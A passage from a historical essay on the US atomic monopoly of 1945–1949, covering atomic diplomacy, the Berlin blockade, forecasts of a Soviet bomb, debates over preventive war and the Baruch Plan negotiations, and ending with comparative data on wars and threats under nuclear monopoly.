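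The bombs also took a long time to prepare. In 1948 a team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one, and all the teams together could prepare two a day. At that rate the arsenal of 50 would have taken almost four weeks. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and according to Avey not one crew hit its target. Half of the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, while the Hiroshima bomb had destroyed buildings out to about 7,000 feet.

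American planners expected a war with the Soviet Union to be long. In 1948 the National Security Council estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. The estimate may have been too pessimistic, but the United States had only two divisions' worth of combat troops in Germany, and the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions in all. The plan was to retreat to Britain and the Suez Canal and bomb Soviet cities and industry from there while raising an army to return.

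The planners did not think that bombing alone would win. In Broiler, they assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, including seven to Moscow, and assumed that the air force would attack again if the first round was not enough. A military review in 1949 estimated that the Trojan plan, an attack on seventy cities, would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. In early 1950, another group of military analysts found that the air force could fly only a third of the missions in the Offtackle plan. It would lose a third of its bombers if it attacked at night and half by day.

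The United States therefore had a nuclear monopoly without a decisive strategic advantage, at least until 1949. It could have killed hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens, but it could not have stopped the Red Army from taking Paris.

### Atomic diplomacy in 1945

American leaders began considering how the bomb could help their diplomacy before they knew it would work. In May 1945 Stimson wrote in his diary that the United States held "a royal straight flush" against the Soviet Union, and that the bomb would be the "master card". Truman told a former ambassador that month that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, after the first test. Gar Alperovitz takes this as evidence that Truman timed the Potsdam conference so that he could use the bomb to intimidate Stalin. Other historians, including Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, deny that the conference's timing was connected to the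 bomb.

Truman and Stimson also considered offering Moscow a nuclear partnership. According to Burr, they agreed in June that this would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. The plan was closer to a bargain than a threat, but they never made Stalin a concrete offer.

At Potsdam, the news of the successful test cheered Truman up enormously, and Stimson wrote that it gave him a new confidence. Truman told Stalin about the weapon but did not threaten him with it. Stalin, who already knew about the project from his spies, told his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, that Truman was trying "to exert pressure, to dominate". The Soviet Union did not loosen its hold on Eastern Europe.

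The most famous threat came in September, when the foreign ministers met in London. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Battle treats the remark as typical of the administration's "wild west" attitude. Byrnes was probably joking, but a Soviet minister could not entirely ignore the remark. Molotov deliberately took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten his government, and the ministers went home without an agreement.

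Stalin did give way on several other matters between 1945 and 1947. He asked to occupy part of Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet command forbade its ships and aircraft to go near the northern island of Hokkaido. Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, a few weeks after the agreed date, and dropped his demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits. He also held back the French and Italian communists. Avey thinks the monopoly contributed to this caution, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid a new war, including the damage from the last one.

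Except in Iran, Stalin gave up things he had asked for but did not have. In Poland and Romania, where his army was already in charge, he gave up very little. If the bomb influenced him at all, it did more to deter new demands than to compel him to reverse what he had already done.

### The Berlin blockade

The hardest test of the monopoly came in 1948. The wartime allies had divided both Germany and Berlin into four parts, and Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States, Britain and France decided to combine their zones into a West German state, and announced a new currency on 18 June. Within a week the Soviet Union had cut the roads, railways and waterways from the western zones to Berlin. The western powers supplied their part of the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

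Stalin knew that his own bomb was getting closer, but Avey argues that he thought he could not wait for it. He feared a revived Germany more than almost anything, and once a West German state existed there would be nothing left to negotiate. He blockaded Berlin to force the western powers either to reopen the German question or to leave the city.

In July the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. These particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and no bombs went with them, although people have often remembered the deployment as a nuclear threat because a B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima. American officials made little effort to pressure Moscow with it, and the Soviets probably knew it was a bluff. They didn't change their behaviour when the bombers arrived.

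The Soviet leadership may not have needed to change its behaviour when the American bombers were announced, because it had been careful from the start of the Berlin crisis. It began with minor harassment in the spring of 1948 to see how the Americans would react. It already assumed that the United States would use nuclear weapons if a war began, and it approved new anti-aircraft defences for Moscow on 30 June, before the bombers were announced. During the blockade, Soviet forces made no preparations for an immediate offensive. They could have jammed the radar that guided the airlift, but they didn't, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes into the city. The Soviets also let a lot of food and coal reach the western sectors from their zone.

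Stalin may have been patient for reasons other than fear of the bomb. As Cox points out in a history of the airlift for the Royal Air Force's journal, the Soviets expected it to fail and could not stop it without an act of war, so in the summer of 1948 Stalin could expect to win by waiting. By the next spring the airlift had plainly succeeded, and he still chose to lose rather than shoot at transport planes. The western powers kept their access to Berlin and went ahead with their German state. His acceptance of that defeat is better evidence of caution, although he could have feared American industry as well as American bombs.

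Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. He relies on what they said about it at other times and on how well their behaviour fits his argument. He quotes the historian David Holloway's conclusion that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more reluctant to use force, but also less willing to compromise for fear of looking weak. The monopoly may have helped prevent a war over the blockade, though it did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing it.

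### Why Stalin did not yield

Stalin told an interviewer in 1946 that the bomb was meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, but in private he called it a "powerful thing". Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat, remembered the General Staff with their heads in their hands, worrying about what ten or fifteen bombs could do to the country's main cities.

Stalin had good reason not to appear intimidated by the bomb. If the Americans saw that a hint about it could win them a concession in Poland, they would have reason to hint again. "A policy of blackmail and intimidation is unacceptable to us," Stalin said, and he explained that he had therefore given no sign that anything could intimidate him. The weaker side in a nuclear monopoly has an unusually strong motive to be stubborn because it expects more demands to follow the first.

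Stalin also understood the limits of the American arsenal. Soviet intelligence obtained secret American and British assessments of a possible war, and one historian thinks it learned how many bombs there were. In 1949 Stalin said that America was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel an attack. An American atomic attack in those years would have done no more damage than the German invasion of 1941, which his government had survived. He did not want to go through that again, but the threat was not enough to make him give up what he had gained in the war.

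The American monopoly made Stalin hurry. Soviet scientists had started work on a bomb in 1940 and again in 1943, but the war left few resources for it. After Hiroshima, Stalin told them that the balance of power had broken and that they must restore it. He made the modest project the country's most urgent one, put Beria in charge, and poured money into it while much of the country was in ruins. He would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. In 1942 he had reportedly scolded scientists who suggested asking President Roosevelt about the American programme, telling them that nobody would share weapons that would dominate the world.

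Some Americans had predicted this. In September 1944 two of the government's chief scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned Stimson about a global arms race and argued for international inspection. The historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think Bush and Conant wrote because Roosevelt's casual belief that the monopoly could last alarmed them. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago predicted that the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb.

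### Secrecy, civilian control and the break with Britain

The monopoly also raised the question of who inside the United States should control the bombs. The order to bomb Japan had let the air force choose the day and the city, and Bernstein and Sherwin argue that tighter control from Washington could have spared Nagasaki. After that attack, Truman ordered that nobody drop a third bomb without his permission. He then signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the whole nuclear programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission would keep the bombs that the military's planes would carry.

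This made it harder for any general to start a nuclear war. It also meant that hardly anyone knew what was in the arsenal. Until the end of 1947, even the officers who wrote the war plans had little idea how powerful the bombs were or how many existed. The war plan Broiler assumed that at least 100 would be available, about twice as many as there were by the middle of 1948.

Congress was no better informed. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 Act, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports that he considered the question fundamental to democratic government. Voters and most of their representatives could not judge whether the United States was relying too much on the bomb, because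 they didn't know how strong its arsenal was. The government kept the size of the stockpile secret until the 1990s.

The United States probably was relying too much on atomic weapons. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget year, and Truman held them to about half of that because he thought rearming would look like preparation for war. The military chiefs saw atomic weapons as the only way to make up for the missing divisions, so the monopoly served as a substitute for an army the country did not want to pay for. Saving this money was one of the monopoly's more definite benefits, though the substitute was never tested in war.

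Britain lost more than any other ally. British and Canadian scientists had helped build the bomb, and in the wartime Quebec Agreement Roosevelt and Churchill had promised that neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. According to Burr, Stimson's committee already recommended in June 1945 that the United States get out of that promise. The 1946 Act then made it illegal to share weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain.

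In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. Britain was the closest partner of the United States and might have wanted a bomb in any case, but the McMahon Act had taken away the main alternative, which was to share the American one. A year later Britain gave up its right to be consulted on the use of the American bomb in return for a limited exchange of information, and six months after that it agreed to host American B-29s. It tested its first bomb in 1952.

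### How long Americans thought it would last

Much of American policy depended on a guess about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects some of the guesses, and his Carnegie Council talk adds Langmuir's:

| Who | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel-winning chemist | Autumn 1945 | 1948 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
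| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the latter |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Langmuir had predicted too early a date, and everyone else in the table had predicted too late a date. The physicists' predictions were more accurate than Groves's, although he knew more secret information than any of them.

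One of those secrets misled Groves. He had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and thought the Soviets would struggle to find any. He could not tell Congress this, so he talked about the poor quality of Soviet engineering instead. The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project more than anything else did. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin could send prospectors all over Central Asia, strip factories from Eastern Europe and divert resources from the civilian economy without answering to voters. Groves had estimated what the Soviet economy could manage under normal circumstances, which did not account for these measures.

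The popular forecast of five years looked more reliable than it was because so many people gave the same number. People who said "five years" in 1945 were often still saying it in 1948, so the predicted date kept getting later. Some meant five years until a first test, while others meant a stockpile or bombers that could reach the United States.

American intelligence was also very weak and had no agents in the Soviet Union. Truman abolished the wartime spy agency in September 1945 and did not create the CIA until two years later. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that the failure was avoidable despite Soviet secrecy. During the war, Groves's own intelligence unit had correctly worked out that Germany was far behind, and its trained staff could have done similar work on the Soviet Union. The government broke up most of the unit after the war and was slow to rebuild it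 because it thought it had plenty of time. Poor intelligence then produced reassuring estimates, which made better intelligence seem less urgent.

The CIA gave 1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, so the 1949 test came less than a year before the CIA had thought possible. Houghton writes that the government's consensus put the earliest likely date at 1953, which makes the surprise look like an error of nearly four years. Policymakers seem to have remembered the later, more reassuring date.

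### What the spies contributed

Few of the forecasters allowed for espionage, because few of them knew how much there had been. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, had separately told the Soviets that a plutonium bomb has to squeeze the plutonium inwards from all sides at once, which is called implosion. This was very useful because plutonium is easier to produce than highly enriched uranium, but it starts to react too early to work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another down a tube. The Nagasaki bomb used implosion, and so did the first Soviet one.

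Spies gave the Soviets about 1,000 pages of relevant material, but not a finished design. Gordin says the pages contained no scales, so nobody could tell from them how big the factories should be. Beria suspected a trick and made his scientists check everything repeatedly. He also showed the pages to so few people that most of the physicists on the project learned about the spying only in the late 1980s.

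The American government gave away a great deal itself when it published an official history of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945. The history explained the main processes and the kinds of plants they required, and Soviet officials translated it and distributed it widely. Gordin thinks the Soviets would have built a bomb almost as quickly without spies. If he is right, better security would have prolonged the monopoly only a little. The most useful secret was that a bomb was possible, and the United States had revealed that by bombing Hiroshima.

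The Soviets kept quiet about their test, apparently because they feared an American attack before they could build a stockpile. But filters on American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up traces of the explosion, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. The Soviet Union had used its only bomb in the test, while the United States had about 170.

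## Why the United States did not make its monopoly permanent

The Soviet test surprised most of the American government, but Bush and Conant had warned of an arms race in 1944 and predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. To prolong the monopoly, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, either by attacking it or by persuading it to accept international control. American leaders decided against an attack, and Stalin would not accept the controls they proposed.

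### The case for fighting early

A country that is losing a military advantage may prefer a war now to a worse war later. Suppose an American planner in 1948 valued continued peace at 70, a war now at 50, and a war after the Soviet Union had atomic bombs at −40. If *q* is the chance of that later war, waiting is worth 70(1 − *q*) − 40*q*, or 70 − 110*q*, so war now is the better choice if *q* is above about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the argument depended on the chance of a later war and on how bad a war now would be. If a war now would also mean losing Western Europe to the Red Army, the planner might value it at only 20, and *q* would have to be above about 45%.

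In both cases, anyone certain of a later war would choose the earlier one. But a planner who expects the monopoly to last another fifteen years loses little by waiting a year, because he can still attack then. The pressure to act is greatest when the advantage is about to disappear. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called his article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954 *A "Wasting Asset"*.

### Who argued for it

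Americans liked to think that their country never attacked first, but some officers justified doing so by redefining what counted as an attack. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, was the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan. He wrote in it that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force would be self-defence (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). By this definition, a country could start a war without leaving its own territory, and the Soviet Union could have used the same reasoning to attack the United States.

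The idea of preventive war reached the White House. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, urged Americans to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It wanted the armed forces to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed these paragraphs for Truman's careful consideration and did not argue against them. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a covering letter that the proposal would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal chose the word "retaliation" to avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

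The board's proposal was ambiguous. Many people who reject preventive war accept pre-emption, which usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. But Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a board member, strongly advocated preventive war in a secret memo of April 1948, and had no objection to "knock[ing] hell out of Moscow" with atomic bombs.

The most public appeals for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told an audience in Boston in August that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Anderson then recommended preventive war in an interview, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, removed him from his post. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that the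 affair had given his views far more publicity than they could otherwise have had. Brodie later described the supporters of preventive war before 1950 as "a very small but earnest minority".

Some famous civilians supported preventive war. An article in Dialogue Review names John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory, and says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported it "at times". *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary of von Neumann quoted him as asking those who proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow why they should not do it today.

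In the late 1940s Russell wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Scholars still disagree about whether this counts as advocating preventive war. Russell denied for a time that he had advocated it, then told the BBC in 1959 that he had and did not regret it. The distinction between threatening war and starting one would have mattered if Stalin had given in. But Stalin had made a policy of not yielding to atomic threats, so the West would probably have had to choose between starting the war and admitting that it was bluffing.

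### How three presidential decisions went

Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile doubts that the memoirs describe the 1940s accurately, because Truman read the later idea of deterrence back into years when his planners were thinking about how to win a war. Gentile is persuasive about the planners, but planning to win a war if one comes is different from planning to start one. Truman also rejected preventive war at the time, calling it a weapon of dictators in a radio address on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech.

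The US government did not adopt a policy on atomic weapons until September 1948, after the Berlin crisis had shown the Pentagon how unprepared it was to use them. According to *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), the policy required the armed forces to prepare for atomic war but left the decision to the president, with no public statement about when he would order it. Truman told his advisers that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. Njolstad's impression is that Truman reserved it for a massive Soviet attack on the United States or its main allies.

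The fullest discussion of preventive war was in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper of April 1950 on strategy towards the Soviet Union. *NSC 68* predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a very heavy surprise attack within four or five years, and named 1954 as the likely year of greatest danger. The argument for an early war should have been strongest in this situation. The paper also considered the claim that free countries might never mobilise fully unless they were already at war, and called it a powerful argument in the light of history.

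It still rejected preventive war, for two kinds of reasons. The military reason was that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions the United States was trying to protect.

The other reasons were moral and political. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, so the United States would struggle to build a stable peace even if it won. The paper made an exception for striking when a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin. It also reported that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to threaten the Soviet Union into an agreement.

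Instead, the paper recommended rearming quickly enough to delay the dangerous year. This offered an alternative to both war now and a worse war later, because a country that can rebuild its advantage does not have to use it before losing it. Truman formally approved the policy on 30 September 1950 and, a week later, a large increase in the production of bomb material. By the end of 1952, according to Njolstad, the United States had more than 1,000 atomic bombs.

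Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was less sure about preventive war in private than in public. In a memo that September to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, he wondered whether an endless, increasingly expensive arms race might force the country to consider starting a war at the best moment, out of duty to future generations. But in August 1954 he told reporters that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed a preventive war. He chose instead to threaten massive retaliation. Under this policy, the United States would not attack first, but it might respond with nuclear weapons even to a limited communist attack.

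### A monopoly for everyone

The alternative to force was to persuade every country to give up independent work on the bomb. In January 1946 James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to study how this might work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Byrnes had become more cooperative after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with Moscow.

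Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main technical expert. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants did not think inspectors could enforce a simple ban. If countries could lawfully mine uranium and run large reactors, an inspector would have to work out what each meant to do with the products. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on all dangerous work. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes. It would also operate the plants that could make bomb material.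 Anyone else who did these things would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs. That government would still need time to build a bomb, and the others would know about the seizure. The plan could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb again, but it would make a surprise attack much harder.

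Under the report's plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly slowly. The consultants thought the monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first negotiations might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The United States could keep making bombs until some later stage, and its plants would stay where they were in the meantime, so it would still be ahead if the agreement collapsed during the transition. Even Leslie Groves signed the letter recommending the report.

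The consultants left the order of the later steps to negotiation. They recognised that this order might determine whether other countries accepted the plan.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman chose him largely because he was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch did not want merely to present a report that others had written. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added two conditions that made the plan much less attractive to the Soviet Union.

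Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers on the Security Council could block action against itself. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, which left too little time for debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

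Several Americans also thought the clause was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. Acheson agreed that the veto would make little difference once the system had broken down. Baruch had therefore made a central demand that would add little to the treaty's force, but he found it hard to compromise because he had told the public how important it was.

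Baruch also arranged the steps to favour the United States, which would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full knowledge only after a system of control was working. A survey of the world's uranium would come near the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then withdraw, having given up very little. Wallace complained that Moscow held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required Moscow to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

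Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet proposal, which reversed the order:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them | Private firms can run many of them under the Authority's supervision | No international ownership |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and time to respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |
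| American bombs | Production stops at a later stage, which negotiators would choose | Production stops once controls are working | All countries destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so Gromyko was asking it to disarm first and trust Soviet courts to punish any Soviet cheating. Most of the American wartime army had gone home, while Soviet troops were still in central Europe. Historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to accept.

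### Why the talks failed

The Soviet position moved a little that autumn. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the country appeared to oppose all verification. Vyacheslav Molotov then publicly denounced the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might one day have atomic bombs too, and "perhaps something else". In November, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, Stalin agreed to offer permanent inspection under the Security Council, where he had a veto.

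On 30 December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. Debate continued into 1948, but the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, published by OSTI, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already ten months old when Baruch presented it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a grave threat to Moscow, which did not want foreigners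 looking around its factories. A survey of Soviet atomic sites could also have given American bombers a list of targets.

American support for a deal was also weak. Baruch and many officials wanted one only if the United States had to give up very little. By 1950 the National Security Council thought the country would have to consider very carefully whether to accept even effective controls on both atomic and conventional weapons, unless other Soviet policies also changed.

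It is less certain that an earlier approach would have failed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before it was finished, but they ignored him. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so telling him would have revealed little, but his general distrust of foreign inspectors suggests it would not have achieved much.

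One American analyst suggested early in 1946 that the monopoly weakened the United States in these negotiations. Other countries were already fairly safe from the bomb because its only owner was tired of war and not aggressive, so they had little to gain from a treaty unless the United States offered to give up its stockpile or its factories. But the United States had a great deal to gain from a treaty that took effect before anyone else had a bomb. The analyst expected other countries to become more interested in limits once they had bombs of their own to bargain with.

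The analyst predicted Soviet behaviour well but overestimated how safe the Soviet leadership felt. Soviet generals feared what a few bombs could do to their cities. This fear gave Stalin a reason to get his own bomb quickly, and he had time to do so because of American restraint. A monopolist may thus find it hard to negotiate from strength, because rivals do not need its treaty if they trust it and will not give up the chance to catch up if they fear it.

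### Why the United States held back

The small arsenal is a good explanation for American restraint in the first few years. A country with nine bombs, or even fifty, could not expect to knock out the Soviet Union. It also could not easily have attacked just the Soviet atomic programme, because its intelligence was too poor. The 1949 review of a planned attack on seventy cities found that bombing might unite the Soviet people and increase their will to fight. But the explanation is weaker after 1950, when the United States built hundreds more bombs and still did not attack.

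The Soviet army explains American restraint over more of the period. However many bombs the United States dropped on the Soviet Union, Soviet troops might still reach the Atlantic before the damage stopped them, and NSC 68 gave this as a main reason against war. Western Europe was in effect a hostage, and by the early 1950s the Soviet Union also had a few atomic bombs to use against it. The harm that a Soviet counter-attack could do was growing along with American strength.

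Moral objections are harder to assess, because politicians like to give moral reasons for doing what is prudent. NSC 68 provides some of the best evidence that these objections were real. After making the military case against an attack, it stated that moral and political considerations were enough to rule one out. The paper was secret, so it was not written to impress the public, although it was meant to persuade Truman to rearm instead. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written when the monopoly was less than a year old, had also treated American reluctance to start wars as a fact and as a military disadvantage.

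This reluctance did not extend to killing civilians. The United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and Gentile found that the planners of Broiler regarded civilian suffering as a bonus. Njolstad saw no sign that Truman would have let moral considerations decide the targets. Americans objected much more strongly to starting a war than to what they would do in one, so the moral obstacle to attacking the Soviet Union would have disappeared if it had fired first.

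Democratic institutions gave these objections some force. Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands, and Vandenberg dismissed Anderson for publicly challenging official policy. Supporters of preventive war knew that public opinion was against them, and one air force colonel wrote in 1948 that somebody would have to "enlighten" the public first. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) describes Americans as ambivalent by 1949. They saw the bomb as a weapon for aggressors, at odds with their constitutional traditions, but also as a cheap way to keep order in the world while nobody else had it.

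Democracies have still considered preventive wars, however. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, cites British talk of destroying rival fleets before they could become dangerous, and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler. The American system also left the final decision to the president. Voters could have punished Truman politically for a surprise attack, but they could not have stopped him from ordering one, because they would have learned about it only afterwards.

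Many officials, including Groves, also thought there was no hurry, and some hoped that better American weapons, or even a Soviet collapse, would keep the country ahead. This helps explain why the wasting-asset argument had so little support before 1949. But Bush, Conant and several physicists had predicted a short monopoly and still did not call for war. After the Soviet test showed that time was short, Truman chose to rearm and develop a hydrogen bomb instead of attacking.

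The record therefore contains some evidence that principle restrained American presidents, but whenever one decided not to attack, he also had strong military reasons to hold back. If the planner in the earlier example could disarm the Soviet Union quickly and lose nothing in Europe, he might value an attack at 80, more than the 70 he gives to continued peace. He would then attack even if he thought the chance of a later war was zero, unless something other than self-interest stopped him. Truman never had the option of such an easy attack, so his restraint is much weaker evidence of how a monopolist with that option would act.

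## Nuclear monopoly and nuclear rivalry compared across many cases

Truman's arsenal was too small to win a quick war, and he lost his monopoly within four years. Later nuclear powers had much bigger arsenals and often faced enemies with no nuclear weapons. None of them used a nuclear weapon in these disputes, and their enemies often attacked or defied them despite their arsenals.

### Why countries without the bomb fight countries that have it

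Using a common list of wars from 1945 to 2010, Avey counted sixteen in which only one side had nuclear weapons and nineteen in which neither did (*Tempting Fate*, 2019). Pairs of countries without nuclear weapons are far more common than pairs with one nuclear member, so these similar totals imply very different rates of war. In a world of 150 countries, eight of them nuclear, 1,136 pairs would have one nuclear member and 10,011 would have none, which would make war about seven times as common per pair under a nuclear monopoly. Nuclear weapons may not be the cause, since nuclear powers tend to be strong countries with interests all over the world, while most other pairs have little to fight about and no way to reach each other.

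Avey thinks a country without nuclear weapons can fight a nuclear power if it keeps the war from becoming too dangerous for its opponent. A nuclear strike might win the war quickly, but it might also ruin the territory in dispute, spread fallout over the attacker's own troops and allies, turn other countries against it, and persuade some of them to build their own nuclear weapons. A nuclear power facing conquest would probably accept these risks, but it would be much less likely to do so in a dispute over a distant border. The country without nuclear weapons therefore guesses how far it can go and stops short.

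If this is right, a weak country can fight a nuclear power more freely than a strong country can. The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in 1948, so Stalin had to be careful over Berlin. A country that could never threaten the American homeland had less reason to worry. Avey predicts that wars under a nuclear monopoly will mostly occur when the nuclear power also has much stronger conventional forces, and that the nuclear power will not face conquest in any of these wars.

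China's attack on American troops in Korea in late 1950 fits this prediction. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but China had none. According to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, a chapter of Avey's book, China could plan to destroy whole American divisions partly because doing so would not endanger the United States itself. Some of America's European allies feared that atomic bombing would bring the Soviet Union into the war while their defences were weak. American officials also worried that Chinese troops might keep advancing even after an atomic attack, which would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

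In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel already had nuclear weapons. Egypt's leaders told Israel, through the Americans, that they did not plan to advance deep into the Sinai or enter Israel. They kept the United States informed because they expected it to restrain Israel. When Israel trapped an Egyptian army, the Soviet Union proposed sending troops to save it. Avey thinks the Soviets would probably have sent them if Israel had used a nuclear weapon. Syria's attack fits the theory less well, because the Golan Heights are right next to Israeli towns.

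Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and ignored American demands to leave. It hoped to kill enough American soldiers to make the United States negotiate or give up. Richard Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked what nuclear weapons could do to the Iraqi army, and reportedly learned that seriously damaging one unit would take seventeen of them. Colin Powell, the country's top general, later wrote that this confirmed any doubts he had about whether they were practical on a battlefield. Nuclear weapons would have been more useful against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, because they would not have needed such precise aim. American aircraft flew about 1,000 patrols and 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces without a single confirmed Scud kill. The United States still relied on conventional weapons, and it won easily.

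These cases explain why leaders thought they could fight a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear strike. It is harder to test whether they judged the limit correctly. Because nobody has launched a nuclear strike since 1945, every country that has fought a nuclear power since then appears to have stayed within the limit. Some may have had room to go much further, and others may have avoided a strike only by luck.

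### Do nuclear weapons make threats work?

Even if a monopoly does not prevent wars, it might help its holder get concessions. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a 2017 book, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when countries demanded a change and threatened force to get it. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening country did not have to use force.

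| Threats that succeeded | Challenger had nuclear weapons | Challenger had none |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| All threats, adjusted for stakes, conventional strength and other factors | 29% | 41% |
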